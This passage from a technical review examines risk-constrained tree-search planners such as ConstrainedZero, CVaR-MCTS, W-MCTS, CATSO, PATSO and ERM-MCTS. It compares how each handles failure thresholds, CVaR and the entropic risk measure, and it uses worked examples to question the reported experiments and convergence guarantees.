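Each action's estimate F is the average, over its visits, of values that combine immediate and future failure risk. The immediate part comes from the belief and the future part from the network at the edge of the tree. The discount δ reduces the weight of future failures, so any value below 1 understates long-run risk. Moss and colleagues contrast this averaging with a 2022 planner by Stefano Carpin and Thomas Thayer that passes the best case up the tree instead, as Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer did with costs.

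The planner then chooses among actions whose F does not exceed a threshold. A fixed threshold can rule out every action, so each belief has its own threshold, which starts at the target Δ and changes during the search. If the latest F is above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ). Otherwise it falls by ηΔ. With Δ = 0.01 and a step size η of 0.1, one estimate above the threshold raises it by 0.099, and it takes 99 estimates below the threshold to undo this.

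This rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that keeps the error rate of predictions near a target when the data change over time. The threshold's rises and falls balance when 1% of the estimates land above it, which does not mean that the agent fails 1% of the time. The selection rule uses the larger of the target and the adjusted threshold, so the limit can loosen but never become stricter than the target. Shortly after a rise, the planner may accept an action with an estimated failure probability of 0.1.

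Despite this, the planner with a movable threshold failed much less often in the experiments than the one with a fixed threshold. Moss and colleagues tested both on LightDark, where the agent must now stop within 1 unit of the origin, on a system that steers one aircraft away from another, and on Spillpoint, a carbon storage problem. The table gives the failure rate over 100 runs, followed by the average return.

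| Planner | LightDark (Δ = 0.01) | Aircraft (Δ = 0.01) | Spillpoint (Δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1%, 13.07 | 0%, −0.74 | 5%, 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 66%, 27.47 | 3%, −1.00 | 69%, 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 1%, 1.86 | 32%, 0.00 | 100%, 6.87 |
| Network's first guess, no search | 1%, 12.88 | 0%, −0.86 | 6%, 2.45 |

They explain that a planner with a fixed threshold ignores the outcomes of its actions. The implementation suggests another reason, since it multiplies an action's score by zero when the action is over the limit. If every action is over the limit, all scores are equal and the choice is arbitrary. The movable threshold always leaves the planner at least one action, and the planner then chooses among these using reward and visit counts.

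The search failed in every Spillpoint run without the network, while the network alone did nearly as well as the full planner. Most of the safety in these tests therefore comes from the training episodes, not from the rollouts at decision time.

The 100 runs are also too few to confirm a 1% limit. A planner with a true failure rate of 3% would fail at most once in 100 runs about 19% of the time. "Safe" here means safe according to the network's estimate and the simulated belief, not the true model. On LightDark the belief consists of 500 sample states, so its smallest non-zero failure probability is 0.002, four times the threshold of 0.0005 in the running example. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the threshold with approximate estimates may cause deviations from the target.

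### Deleting unsafe actions from the tree

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object to planners that allow unsafe actions into the search. Until a planner with a Lagrange multiplier λ converges, the averages that guide its search include rollouts through unsafe actions. They add that a large λ also makes these averages noisy. In the running example at λ = 1,000, the penalized return of the risky action has a standard deviation of about 32, while the two actions' rewards differ by 1 before the penalty.

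Their planner applies the limit on beliefs from their 2023 paper in its strictest form, where every simulated future has to pass. On the way down the tree, it checks each new belief against Δ. If a belief fails, the planner immediately deletes the action that led there and subtracts that action's contribution from the values and visit counts above it, so the remaining averages describe only plans that have passed so far. The user can stop the search at any time and get an action that is safe according to the current tree.

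The planner checks each belief twice, once after the action and again after the observation. The first check covers observations that the search has not sampled, since the belief before an observation is the average of the beliefs that can follow it. Suppose Δ = 0.01 and one observation, with probability 0.04, implies a 50% chance of collision. The average risk is then at least 0.02, so the first check deletes the action. Without that check, a tree with 20 sampled observations would miss the dangerous one 44% of the time.

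An average can still hide a rarer dangerous observation. If that observation has probability 0.01 and the others carry no risk, the average risk is 0.005 and the action passes the first check. There is then an 82% chance that none of the 20 sampled observations is the dangerous one. Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that passing the first check is necessary for all later beliefs to be safe, and state that it is not sufficient.

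Zhitnikov and Indelman report that in simulations of several continuous problems, their planner's actions were much safer than the baseline's even after very few rollouts, and earned more reward. They also prove that a version of the planner converges as the search grows. The safety guarantee for an unfinished search is narrower because it covers only the beliefs in the tree. They call an action dangerous if it is believed to be dangerous.

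When the limit is very low, this kind of check can delete actions that meet the limit and keep actions that exceed it. Suppose each belief consists of 100 sample states, drawn afresh each time, and Δ = 0.0005. One failed sample state in a belief puts its estimated risk at 0.01, twenty times the limit, so the planner deletes the action. If the action's true risk is 0.0001, well within the limit, the planner has a 39% chance of deleting it within 50 simulated beliefs and a 99% chance within 500. An action with a true risk of 0.001, twice the limit, has a 37% chance of surviving ten simulated beliefs. Zhitnikov and Indelman note that the robot's possible positions and movements must be bounded for the constraint to stay feasible as the search converges. Otherwise some simulated belief would eventually fail.

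### Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

Under a limit on failure probability, a scraped wall counts the same as a head-on crash. Zhitnikov and Indelman suggested in 2023 that a planner could limit the CVaR of how far a robot enters an obstacle, which measures how bad a collision would be. Zhang and colleagues' planners instead limit the CVaR of a run's total cost.

Their first planner, CVaR-MCTS, has a price λ_s and a remaining allowance B_s at every state s. At each step down the tree, it picks the action that maximises

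Q(s,a) + β_R w(s,a) − λ_s [CVaR(s,a) + β_C w(s,a) − B_s]

where w(s,a) = √(ln N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))). Q is the average reward, and CVaR(s,a) is the tail average of the rollout costs so far. After a rollout, the planner adds η(CVaR − B_s) to λ_s and resets it to zero if the result is negative, with η as the step size. The allowance starts at Δ at the root, and the planner updates it by subtracting the estimated CVaR of the chosen action.

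The notation does not make clear whether the planner subtracts this amount once for each step along a path or again after every rollout. Subtracting it after every rollout would defeat the purpose, because a state with an allowance of 4 and an estimated CVaR of 0.5 would have nothing left after eight rollouts, and λ would then rise even if the true risk were acceptable. Subtracting it once per step fits the paper's description of an allowance that shrinks as costs accrue during an episode.

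If the only cost is a catastrophe of fixed size, limiting CVaR amounts to limiting the probability of failure, and CVaR-MCTS detects the danger no sooner than CC-POMCP does. When costs vary in size, estimating CVaR takes more data than estimating an average, because the estimate depends on only the worst outcomes. After 1,000 visits, those are the worst 100 at τ = 0.1 and the worst ten at τ = 0.01.

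Their second planner, Wasserstein-MCTS or W-MCTS, adds a safety margin for the error in these estimates. It considers all distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the observed one. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The worst CVaR among them is at most

CVaR(s,a) + L ε₀/√N(s)

where L is a constant that says how strongly the CVaR can react to a shift in the distribution, and ε₀ sets the initial size of the margin. For τ = 0.1, L can be as large as 10. With ε₀ = 0.1, the margin is then 0.1 after 100 visits, 0.03 after 1,000 and 0.01 after 10,000. To conclude that an action without a single catastrophe is within a limit of 0.005, the planner would need 40,000 visits. With a tenth of that ε₀, 400 would be enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting ε₀ from historical data or domain knowledge, and they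 write that their experiments do not use this information.

The margin is also the same for all actions at a state, because it depends on N(s) and not on N(s,a). Using the larger estimate in W-MCTS's selection rule therefore lowers every action's score by the same amount, λ_s L ε₀/√N(s), and does not change their order. The margin can affect the search only if it also enters the update of λ, but Zhang and colleagues describe the substitution only for the selection rule. Without that change to the update, the formulas would make W-MCTS choose the same actions as CVaR-MCTS. The margin is also no larger for rarely tried actions, whose tail estimates are the least reliable.

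### Tests on a grid and in traffic

In the grid experiment, an agent crosses a map from one corner to the opposite corner and incurs a one-time cost of 1 for entering a hazard cell. The planning horizon is 25 steps, and the limit on the CVaR at τ = 0.1 is 0.2 times the horizon, or 5. Ordinary tree search often crossed the hazards, while both new planners went around them and brought the CVaR below the limit within 2,000 episodes. Each hazard cell is fixed and its cost is incurred on entry, so a planner can detect it on the first visit. This makes it far easier to detect than a one-in-a-thousand event, although Zhang and colleagues write that the sparse hazard cells mimic rare but catastrophic events.

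The larger experiment uses a driving simulator with four scenarios: a highway, a roundabout, an intersection and a racetrack. The car can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing, and the planning horizon is 20 steps. Each step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1, where a crash costs 1 and lesser faults, such as drifting out of the lane, cost less. Zhang and colleagues compared seven algorithms over 30 runs, including TRPO-Lagrange and CPPO, which learn a policy without tree search. The highway results were as follows:

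| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | CVaR at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.148 | 0.236 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.298 |
| Risk-Averse MCTS | 0.666 | 0.313 | 0.417 |
| C-MCTS | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.563 |
| Ordinary MCTS | 0.414 | 0.573 | 0.695 |
| TRPO-Lagrange | 0.342 | 0.651 | 0.739 |
| CPPO | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.788 |

The ranking was the same in the other three scenarios, where W-MCTS had a CVaR of 0.240 to 0.270. It also reached a stable reward in the fewest steps. Threshold UCT was not among the seven algorithms.

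These figures do not show whether any planner kept to its limit, because it is unclear whether the table gives total or per-step costs. The stated limit is again 0.2 times the horizon, which is 4 for the whole run or 0.2 per step. If the costs are totals, all seven algorithms were far below the limit, including ordinary tree search, which ignores cost. If they are per step, as the size of the rewards suggests, all seven were above it, including W-MCTS.

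Reward and average cost also add up to between 0.98 and 1.00 in every row, and the sums are almost the same in the other scenarios. A planner that earned more reward therefore also had a lower cost, so the experiment did not test how the planners trade one against the other. This relationship also makes it hard to explain why ordinary tree search, which optimizes only for reward, earned about half as much as W-MCTS.

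Costs in these tests were frequent and had mild tails. The CVaR was between 1.1 and 1.6 times the average cost in every scenario, whereas for the risky action in the running example it is ten times the average at the same τ. Thirty runs were also too few to reliably detect a rare catastrophe. If each of the 20 steps had carried a hazard with p = 0.001, there would have been a 55% chance that all 30 runs avoided it.

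## What changes when risk is part of the objective?

A planner that minimises risk directly doesn't need the threshold Δ or the Lagrange multiplier λ. It treats rewards as negative costs and looks for the plan whose total cost has the lowest risk, measured by CVaR, for example. CVaR-MCTS, the planner of Zhang and colleagues, only limits CVaR. Tree search computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, which works for averages but not for the CVaR of the total cost.

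### Why CVaR cannot be computed step by step

Suppose a run enters a hazardous state with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends without cost. In the hazardous state, the agent can gamble, which causes a catastrophe of cost 1 with probability 0.1, or take a detour with a guaranteed cost of 0.5. The tail share τ is 0.1.

Static CVaR applies the risk measure once, to the total cost. Gambling ends in catastrophe in 1% of runs. Those runs make up a tenth of the worst tenth, so the static CVaR is 0.1. Taking the detour costs 0.5 in exactly a tenth of runs, so its static CVaR is 0.5, and the gamble looks better from the start. But once the agent is in the hazardous state, gambling carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. The worst tenth of outcomes from there are all catastrophes, so the gamble's CVaR is 1 and the detour looks better.

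A planner that works back from the end reaches the hazardous state first. It keeps the detour there and discards the gamble, which rules out the plan with the lowest static CVaR before it gets to the start. To avoid this, it would need the right tail share for each state. Here the runs that enter the hazardous state are the worst tenth, so the right share inside it is 1, a plain average. If half of all runs entered the state, the right share for the gamble would be 0.2. The share depends on how often runs reach the state and on the costs of the other branches, but a backup uses only information from below the state.

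Nested CVaR avoids the problem by applying the measure again at every step:

V(s) = min over a of CVaR_τ[cost + V(s′)]

where s′ is the random next state. The gamble has a value of 1 in the hazardous state. Seen from the start, the plan therefore leads to a value of 1 with probability 0.1, and the CVaR of that is again 1.

| Measure | Gamble | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost from the start | 0.01 | 0.05 |
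| Static CVaR from the start | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| CVaR on reaching the hazardous state | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nested CVaR from the start | 1 | 0.5 |

In *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011) describe the change of preference as time inconsistency. Under a static measure, a decision maker can find one cost riskier than another in every situation that may arise tomorrow, yet less risky today. They cite the result that every time-consistent measure consists of one-step measures applied in sequence, as nested CVaR does.

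The inconsistency affects what an agent does, because tree search replans at each decision. Suppose the planner minimises static CVaR in every new search. At the start, it calculates a risk of 0.1, assuming the agent will take the gamble. If the agent then enters the hazardous state, the next search picks the detour, so the true static CVaR of the agent's behaviour is 0.5. If another route with a certain cost of 0.2 had been available at the start, the planner would have rejected it for a plan that it later abandoned.

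### What each version means for a user

Static CVaR applies to complete runs, so a user can check it by recording many runs and averaging the worst tenth. This suits someone who cares about a whole fleet's record. It only describes the agent's behaviour if the agent sticks to its first plan.

Nested CVaR is consistent from one decision to the next, but it doesn't correspond to any simple statistic of complete runs. Iancu and colleagues write that even if every step uses the same risk measure, the composed measure bears no immediate relation to it. Managers they talked to felt that the composed measure could be "overly conservative", because it compounds risk over time. In the example above, this compounding gives a catastrophe that happens in one run in a hundred the same value as a certain one.

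Nested CVaR can also be less conservative than static CVaR. Suppose the agent takes the risky action of the running example (p = 0.001) at each of 100 steps, and the first catastrophe ends the run. About 9.5% of runs fail, so nearly all of the worst tenth are failures, and the static CVaR at τ = 0.1 is 0.95. Nested CVaR averages over the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, and the catastrophe makes up a hundredth of that tenth. This raises the effective hazard from 0.001 to 0.01 per step and gives a value of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The nested value is lower because static CVaR counts every failing run at ten times its probability, while nested CVaR slightly lowers a run's weight at each step without a catastrophe. A failure at step 80 therefore counts only about five times its probability.

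Iancu and colleagues prove that applying the same risk measure at every step can, in general, either overestimate or underestimate the static measure. Using a plain average at one of the steps instead gives a lower bound. An upper bound requires using the worst case at the last step. For the gamble, averaging at the last step gives 0.1 and using the worst case there gives 1. The upper bound is safe but not very informative, because it stays at 1 however unlikely the catastrophe in the hazardous state is.

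### Keeping whole distributions in the tree

*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces two planners for nested CVaR, CATSO and PATSO. Both planners work with returns, so the worst outcomes are in the lower tail.

CVaR can't be computed from an average alone, so CATSO and PATSO store a distribution of returns for every action in the tree. After a rollout passes through an action, the planner adds one sample to that action's distribution, equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted current value of the next state. Each state stores only the average of its actions' CVaRs, weighted by visits, so the planner doesn't have to combine whole distributions on the way up the tree. With τ = 1, the method becomes ordinary averaging.

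To choose an action inside the tree, the planners use Thompson sampling, which draws one distribution at random from those that fit the data. They compute the CVaR of the drawn distribution, add an exploration bonus, and pick the action with the highest sum. The bonus is

C × N(s)^(1/4) / √N(s,a)

The polynomial bonus replaces the logarithm in UCT's bonus with a power of the visit count, so it grows faster. In the earlier UCT example, with the same C = √2, it gives the worse action about 108 visits after 1,000 rollouts and 480 after 10,000, compared with 36 and 62 under UCT. The chance of having seen a one-in-a-thousand hazard under that action is therefore 10% after 1,000 rollouts and 38% after 10,000. Trinh and colleagues need the faster growth to prove that the error of the root value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

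The two planners represent the return distributions differently, which matters for catastrophes that no rollout has hit. PATSO stores the observed returns as particles and merges the two closest when there are more than a fixed number. Thompson sampling therefore only reweights returns that have already occurred. If an action's rollouts have all given the same return without a catastrophe, it has a single particle and every draw gives the same CVaR.

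CATSO divides a range of returns into levels and counts how many samples fall nearest to each. Every count starts at one, a uniform prior, so bad outcomes that have never occurred still get some weight if they lie within the range. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, however, the range started as 0 to 0.01 and expanded whenever a sample fell outside it, so a catastrophe worse than any seen so far had no weight.

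Suppose that the risky action pays 2 and a catastrophe takes away 10, so that a use returns 2 or −8. The true CVaR at τ = 0.1 is then 1.9. With 101 levels for CATSO, the planners' estimates would be:

| Visits so far | PATSO | CATSO, expanding range | CATSO, fixed range −8 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, no catastrophe | 2.0 | 0.2 | −7.0 |
| 1,000, no catastrophe | 2.0 | 1.1 | −2.6 |
| 100, one catastrophe | 1.0 | −7.1 | −7.1 |

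PATSO is too optimistic until the first catastrophe occurs and moderately pessimistic afterwards. CATSO with a fixed range is very pessimistic from the beginning, but this does not help it find the dangerous action, because the safe action that always returns 1 also has an estimate of −7.0 after 100 visits. The size of the penalty also depends on how many levels the designer chose. After 1,000 visits without a catastrophe, the estimate is −2.6 with 101 levels and 0.7 with 26. With an expanding range, the first catastrophe lowers the estimate from about 0.2 to −7.1, because the range then includes a hundred levels down to −8, each starting with a count of one.

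### Five benchmarks with frequent disasters

Trinh and colleagues compared their planners with UCT and with two variants of it that back up values differently. Each planner ran 10,000 to 100,000 simulations, depending on the problem, with 50 random seeds and 200 evaluation runs per seed. The benchmarks were:

- Risky Treasure: a safe reward of 2, or a branch that pays 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise. The agent sees a noisy hint and can abort for −1.
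- Autonomous Vehicle: a route through a road network of lanes, streets, main roads and highways with random costs.
- Risky Shortcut: a short path past a cliff, where wind pushes the agent down with probability 0.02 in a windy cell.
- Betting Game: six rounds of choosing what fraction of the bankroll to bet.
- Guarded Maze: a short path past a guard, who may impose a large penalty, or a longer safe path.

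The table gives the share of evaluation runs with a catastrophe, followed by the value gap, the distance between the optimal nested CVaR at the root and the one the planner achieved or estimated. The two UCT variants did about as badly as UCT.

| Benchmark | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Treasure | 59.9%, 12.0 | 0%, 0.02 | 0%, 0 |
| Autonomous Vehicle | 1.4%, 7.57 | 1.7%, 1.43 | 0%, 5.06 |
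| Risky Shortcut | 4.0%, 20.0 | 0%, 0.53 | 0%, 2.75 |
| Betting Game | 10.6%, 0.062 | 1.0%, 0.024 | 4.2%, 0.008 |
| Guarded Maze | 30.9%, 0.126 | 0.7%, 0.012 | 0%, 0.033 |

The new planners had far fewer catastrophes on four of the five problems. Planners with a small value gap were not always safe. CATSO had the smallest gap on Autonomous Vehicle but slightly more catastrophes than UCT, and PATSO had the smallest gap in the Betting Game but went bankrupt four times as often as CATSO. The gap measures the accuracy of the root value, and a planner with a more accurate value can still recommend a worse action.

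In Risky Treasure, the change of objective greatly reduces the average return. Always taking the branch and going through with it earns 0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 10 = 194 on average, compared with 2 for the safe option. CATSO and PATSO chose the safe option, which is correct for CVaR at τ = 0.25 because the worst quarter of the branch's outcomes all return −10, whatever the size of the prize. Few users would want that choice. UCT's 60% failure rate comes from taking the branch, as almost any risk-neutral person would.

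The tests provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. Trinh and colleagues describe the highway penalties in Autonomous Vehicle as rare and extreme, but the largest highway cost has a probability of 0.4. UCT's low catastrophe rate in that test suggests that it seldom took the high-risk roads. The wind in Risky Shortcut is also easy to find with 10,000 or more simulations.

The comparison also favours the new planners in two ways. Every baseline maximises average return, so the results confirm that optimising for the tail improves tail returns, but not that CATSO or PATSO beats other risk-averse planners. Trinh and colleagues also tuned τ for each problem, choosing 0.05 for two and 0.25 for the other three. In practice, users would set τ before the search, based on how much risk they accept. A separate issue is that the planners optimise nested CVaR, while the reported tail returns are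 static CVaRs over the evaluation runs. The two measures favour similar actions on these problems, but the gamble and the detour show that they can favour different ones.

### The entropic measure and its changing β

The entropic risk measure (ERM) avoids the choice between static and nested risk, because the two are the same for it. The exponential of a sum is a product, so a planner can take the average over the last step first and then the average over the step before, without losing anything. Take the gamble again, with β = 10. In the hazardous state, its ERM is

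(1/10) ln(0.9 + 0.1 e¹⁰) = 0.77

Applying the measure again at the start gives (1/10) ln(0.9 + 0.1 e^(10 × 0.77)) = 0.54. The total cost is 1 in 1% of runs, so its ERM is (1/10) ln(0.99 + 0.01 e¹⁰), also 0.54.

The detour has an ERM of 0.5 in the hazardous state and 0.28 from the start, so the agent prefers it at both points. The preference changes at β = 4.39, and it changes at the same β before and after the agent has entered the hazardous state. Santos and colleagues cite results that no other risk measure of the total cost has this property. (The plain average and the worst case do, but they are the two limits of the ERM.)

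If the problem discounts later costs by a factor γ per step, the decomposition stays exact only if β shrinks as well. At depth h the planner has to use

β_h = β × γ^h

because a cost at that depth contributes only γ^h of its size to the total. With β = 10 and γ = 0.95, β_h is 3.6 at depth 20. The agent becomes less averse to risks that lie further ahead. It would plan to take the detour if the hazardous state came up within 16 steps and to gamble if it came up later, where β_h is below 4.39. The planner must also carry the smaller β along as the agent acts. If each new search starts again from β = 10, an agent that planned to gamble at step 17 will take the detour when it gets there, which is the same inconsistency that static CVaR has. At γ = 1, β never changes and the problem disappears.

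### Tree search with the entropic measure

The planner of Santos and colleagues, ERM-MCTS, keeps the usual cycle of rollouts and replaces the average with the ERM. For each action in the tree, it stores the total cost from that point on of every rollout that took the action. The estimate for action a in state s is

(1/β_h) ln( average of exp(β_h × cost) )

The planner subtracts a bonus from each action's estimate and picks the action with the lowest result. In the experiments the bonus was 0.3 × N(s)^(1/4) / √N(s,a), the same form as in CATSO. The estimate converges more slowly when β is larger.

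In the running example with β = 10, the true ERM of the risky action's cost is about 0.31. The estimate is 0 until a catastrophe is sampled, as it is for every other measure that relies on sampled costs alone. If one catastrophe occurs in 100 visits, the estimate rises to about 0.54. This is 1.7 times the true value, while the estimated average cost is ten times its true value. The logarithm in the ERM dampens the overestimate. If no more catastrophes occur, the ERM estimate falls back to 0.31 at visit 1,000.

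The logarithm doesn't help with catastrophes the planner hasn't seen, and a large β makes the objective depend on ever rarer ones. At β = 10, a catastrophe with a cost of 1 and a probability of one in 22,000 raises the true ERM to 0.07, but a planner would need about 66,000 visits to see it with 95% confidence. In general, catastrophes of this cost begin to matter when their probability is around e^(−β), so a search with n visits to an action can only inform the choice of β up to about ln n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 visits and 9.2 for 10,000.

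Exploration during search also distorts the estimate, because the stored totals include moves that the planner made only to explore. Suppose an action leads to a state with two options, one that always has a cost of 0 and one that always has a cost of 1. The true value of the state is 0. With the bonus above, ERM-MCTS tries the second option about three times in 1,000 rollouts, which is enough to raise the estimate for the action above it to 0.42 at β = 10. An average would rise by only 0.003. The effect shrinks as n grows, but at 1,000 rollouts it can make a harmless action look worse than the risky one.

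### Searching for the best utility of the total

An earlier, more general planner by Conor Hayes and several coauthors maximises the expected utility of the total return, where the utility can be any function of that return, such as one that penalises large losses more than proportionally. One version chooses actions with a bonus like UCT's, and the other uses Thompson sampling from an approximate distribution over the utility of the returns.

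With a nonlinear u, the best action can depend on the cost accumulated so far. Suppose a user only minds total costs above 0.5, and the agent can choose either a certain cost of 0.4 or a 0.1 probability of a cost of 1. If the agent has accumulated no cost, the certain option is better because the total stays below 0.5, while the risky option has an expected excess of 0.05. If it has already accumulated 0.5, the risky option is better because it adds an expected excess of 0.1, while the certain option adds 0.4. The planner therefore has to track the accumulated cost. Santos and colleagues point out that this amounts to ordinary tree search on a problem that includes the accumulated cost in its state and is scored only at the end, by u of the total. The exponential utility is an exception because past cost multiplies the utility of every option by the same factor. This doesn't change which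 option is best, so the ERM needs no record of past costs.

Utility search also opens a way to static CVaR. By the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev,

CVaR_τ(X) = min over w of ( w + E[max(X − w, 0)] / τ )

For a fixed w, the planner only has to minimise the expected excess of the total cost over w, which is an expected utility of the total. In the example with the hazardous state, the best w for the gamble is 0, so the excess is the cost itself, and the planner picks the gamble over the detour because its expected cost is 0.01 rather than 0.05. If it keeps w = 0 after the agent enters the hazardous state, it picks the gamble there too, so the agent carries out the plan that had a static CVaR of 0.1 at the start. But the planner has to find w, and if it runs a separate search for each of ten candidate values, 1,000 rollouts leave 100 for each.

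Santos and colleagues adapted the Hayes planner to the exponential utility and compared it with ERM-MCTS on three problems, with γ = 1 and 5,000 rollouts per search:

- A problem with four states, in which the agent chooses between a moderate cost per step and a gamble between a low and a high one.
- A 5 × 3 grid with slippery cells, each of which sends the agent into a pit with probability 0.01. The safer path has one such cell and the riskier, cheaper path has three.
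- Bin packing, where a robot sorts five groceries into bags. Heavy items can crush fragile ones and liquids can spill, and opening a new bag has a smaller cost.

The table gives the ERM of the total cost over 500 runs, with costs rescaled to between 0 and 1. Lower is better. The researchers could also compute the optimal policy exactly for the two small problems.

| Problem | β | Optimal policy | ERM-MCTS | Utility search |
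|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 5 | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.242 |
| Four states | 25 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.286 |
| Grid | 5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.151 |
| Grid | 25 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.186 |
| Bin packing | 1 | – | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Bin packing | 25 | – | 0.068 | 0.072 |

ERM-MCTS did about as well as the optimal policy in 18 of the 19 settings that Santos and colleagues tried on the small problems. Utility search was often somewhat worse, but the confidence intervals overlap in most settings, with the four-state problem at β = 5 the clear exception. One likely reason for the difference is that the utility exp(25 × cost) ranges over more than ten orders of magnitude, so a bonus of ordinary size has almost no effect on the search. ERM-MCTS takes the logarithm first and compares estimates on the scale of the costs.

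In bin packing, raising β from 1 to 25 cut the number of accidents over 500 runs from 40 to 7 for ERM-MCTS and from 40 to 5 for utility search, a difference between methods that is well within the noise. How risk-averse a β of 25 is depends on the unit of cost. An ERM of 0.068 over 500 runs at that β is possible only if no run cost more than about a third of the maximum. The accidents were therefore mild on the rescaled cost scale, and the effective aversion was much weaker than β = 25 would imply for a catastrophe of cost 1.

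As with CATSO and PATSO, the hazards in the ERM-MCTS experiments were common enough for the search to find. Placing a hard 500-gram item on a fragile one crushes the fragile item with probability 0.05, so with 5,000 rollouts ERM-MCTS could sample this accident, or a fall from a slippery cell, many times near the root. To have a 95% chance of sampling a one-in-a-thousand accident at least once, it would have to use more than half of those rollouts on a single action.

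## Do the guarantees hold at the budgets planners use?

Most of these planners have a theorem about convergence or safety, but the theorem can support a single decision only if it applies at the planner's budget. Published budgets range from a few hundred simulations per decision for Threshold UCT (T-UCT) to 100,000 for CATSO and PATSO. In the table, K is the number of cost limits, and ε₀ is the initial width of W-MCTS's safety margin.

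| Planner | What the theorem covers | Kind of guarantee | Rate or number | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-POMCP | Best action under a limit on expected cost | Asymptotic | None | Unlimited rollouts |
| T-UCT | Expected cost at most Δ + ε | Asymptotic | None | A feasible policy exists |
| RAMCP | Probability of missing a required payoff | Any number of rollouts | The larger of Δ and the computed bound u | Exact transition probabilities |
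| Zhitnikov and Indelman's anytime planner | Risk of the beliefs in the tree | Any number of rollouts | Every belief in the tree within Δ | Beliefs outside the tree not covered |
| CVaR-MCTS | Static CVaR at most Δ + ε | Finite-sample | 4 ln(2K/δ)/(τ²ε²) visits to each node | Independent rollouts, estimate already within Δ |
| W-MCTS | Static CVaR at most Δ | Finite-sample | Failure probability 2/T² + 2 exp(−2ε₀²) after T rollouts | Independent rollouts, estimate plus margin within Δ |
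| CATSO, PATSO | Nested CVaR of the root | Rate only | Error of order n^(−1/2) | Bounded rewards, one best action per state |
| ERM-MCTS | ERM of the total cost | Rate only | Order exp(2βR) n^(−1/2) at a single node | Bounded costs, one best action per state |

The papers call the last two results non-asymptotic because these results describe how fast the error shrinks. But the papers omit the constant in front of the rate, so nobody can work out the error at a given n.

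### How a bound climbs the tree

The proofs for CATSO, PATSO and ERM-MCTS build on a 2020 analysis by Devavrat Shah, Qiaomin Xie and Zhi Xu. A state in the tree is like a row of slot machines, one for each action, whose payout distributions change because the search below each action keeps changing its choices. This is called a non-stationary bandit.

The analysis starts at the leaves, where averages concentrate around their expected values. It then assumes that, after n visits, each action's average is off by more than z/√n with probability at most θ/z^ξ, for some constants θ and ξ. Under that assumption, the state's average satisfies a bound of the same form with new constants. Repeating this step at each level extends the bound to the root.

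The bound at each step shrinks like a power of z, whereas the bound for an average of independent samples would shrink exponentially. All three planners use the polynomial exploration bonus because it has to allow for these larger errors. According to Santos and colleagues, Shah, Xie and Xu also claim that Kocsis and Szepesvári's original proof for UCT is incorrect because it assumes an independence that does not hold in a tree. If they are right, the polynomial error rate usually quoted for UCT lacks a valid proof. Shah, Xie and Xu's own result covered only problems in which each action has one certain outcome, and Cömer and colleagues extended it to random outcomes in 2025.

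With the polynomial bonus, the number of visits also falls more slowly with depth. Ignoring constants, an action that looks bad gets about √N of the N visits to its state, compared with ln N under UCT. After 10,000 rollouts, a path that looks worse at every level has about 100 visits at the first level, 10 at the second and 3 at the third, compared with 9, 2 and 1 under UCT.

In the worst case, the number of rollouts UCT needs can grow very quickly with depth. In the binary tree from *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, by Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos, the nested exponentials come to 3.8 million rollouts at depth 4 and a number with more than 1.6 million digits at depth 5, ignoring constants. UCT's convergence theorem still applies to this tree because UCT keeps trying every action, so an asymptotic guarantee can mean little in practice.

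### Convergence without a number

Lee and colleagues prove that CC-POMCP converges as the number of simulations goes to infinity, but their result covers only one search at a time. Kurečka and colleagues give an example in which CC-POMCP's threshold rule breaks the cost limit, and more rollouts per decision would not prevent this.

The theorem for T-UCT covers the whole run. If some feasible policy exists, then for every ε > 0 there is an n such that T-UCT with n rollouts per decision has an expected cost of at most Δ + ε. The theorem guarantees nothing about reward, so a planner that always minimized expected cost would satisfy it too.

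The proof has three steps:

1. With enough rollouts, the search visits every history that has a positive probability as often as required.
2. The estimated transition probabilities then come close to the true ones.
3. The remaining errors, added up over the horizon, raise the expected cost by at most ε.

Kurečka and colleagues do not calculate n, but the steps of their proof allow a rough estimate. With ε = 0.05, the excess allowed under their weak measure, and the 100-step horizon of their small mazes, the proof allows an error of ε/(4 × 100) = 0.000125 in the expected cost of each step. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the estimated probabilities can then differ from the true ones by about 0.00025 in total. Reaching that accuracy takes on the order of 16 million visits to each history.

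According to the proof, each action also gets a number of visits proportional to the logarithm of its state's visits. In the scaled example, UCT gives the worse action 8 ln N visits in N rollouts in the long run. At that rate, visiting one poorly rated first move 16 million times would take e^2,000,000 rollouts, a number with almost 870,000 digits.

T-UCT does not need this much in practice, because most of those histories lie in branches the agent will never enter. It met the limit in most configurations with 268 to 1,041 simulations per decision. The evidence for its safety at these budgets is therefore entirely experimental, and the experiments include no hazard with a probability below 0.02.

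### Rates with hidden constants

The proof of CATSO's n^(−1/2) rate covers a grid of return levels fixed before the search. The experiments use an expanding grid, which Trinh and colleagues describe as an implementation heuristic outside the proof. A fixed grid and PATSO's merging of particles both add rounding error that more rollouts do not remove.

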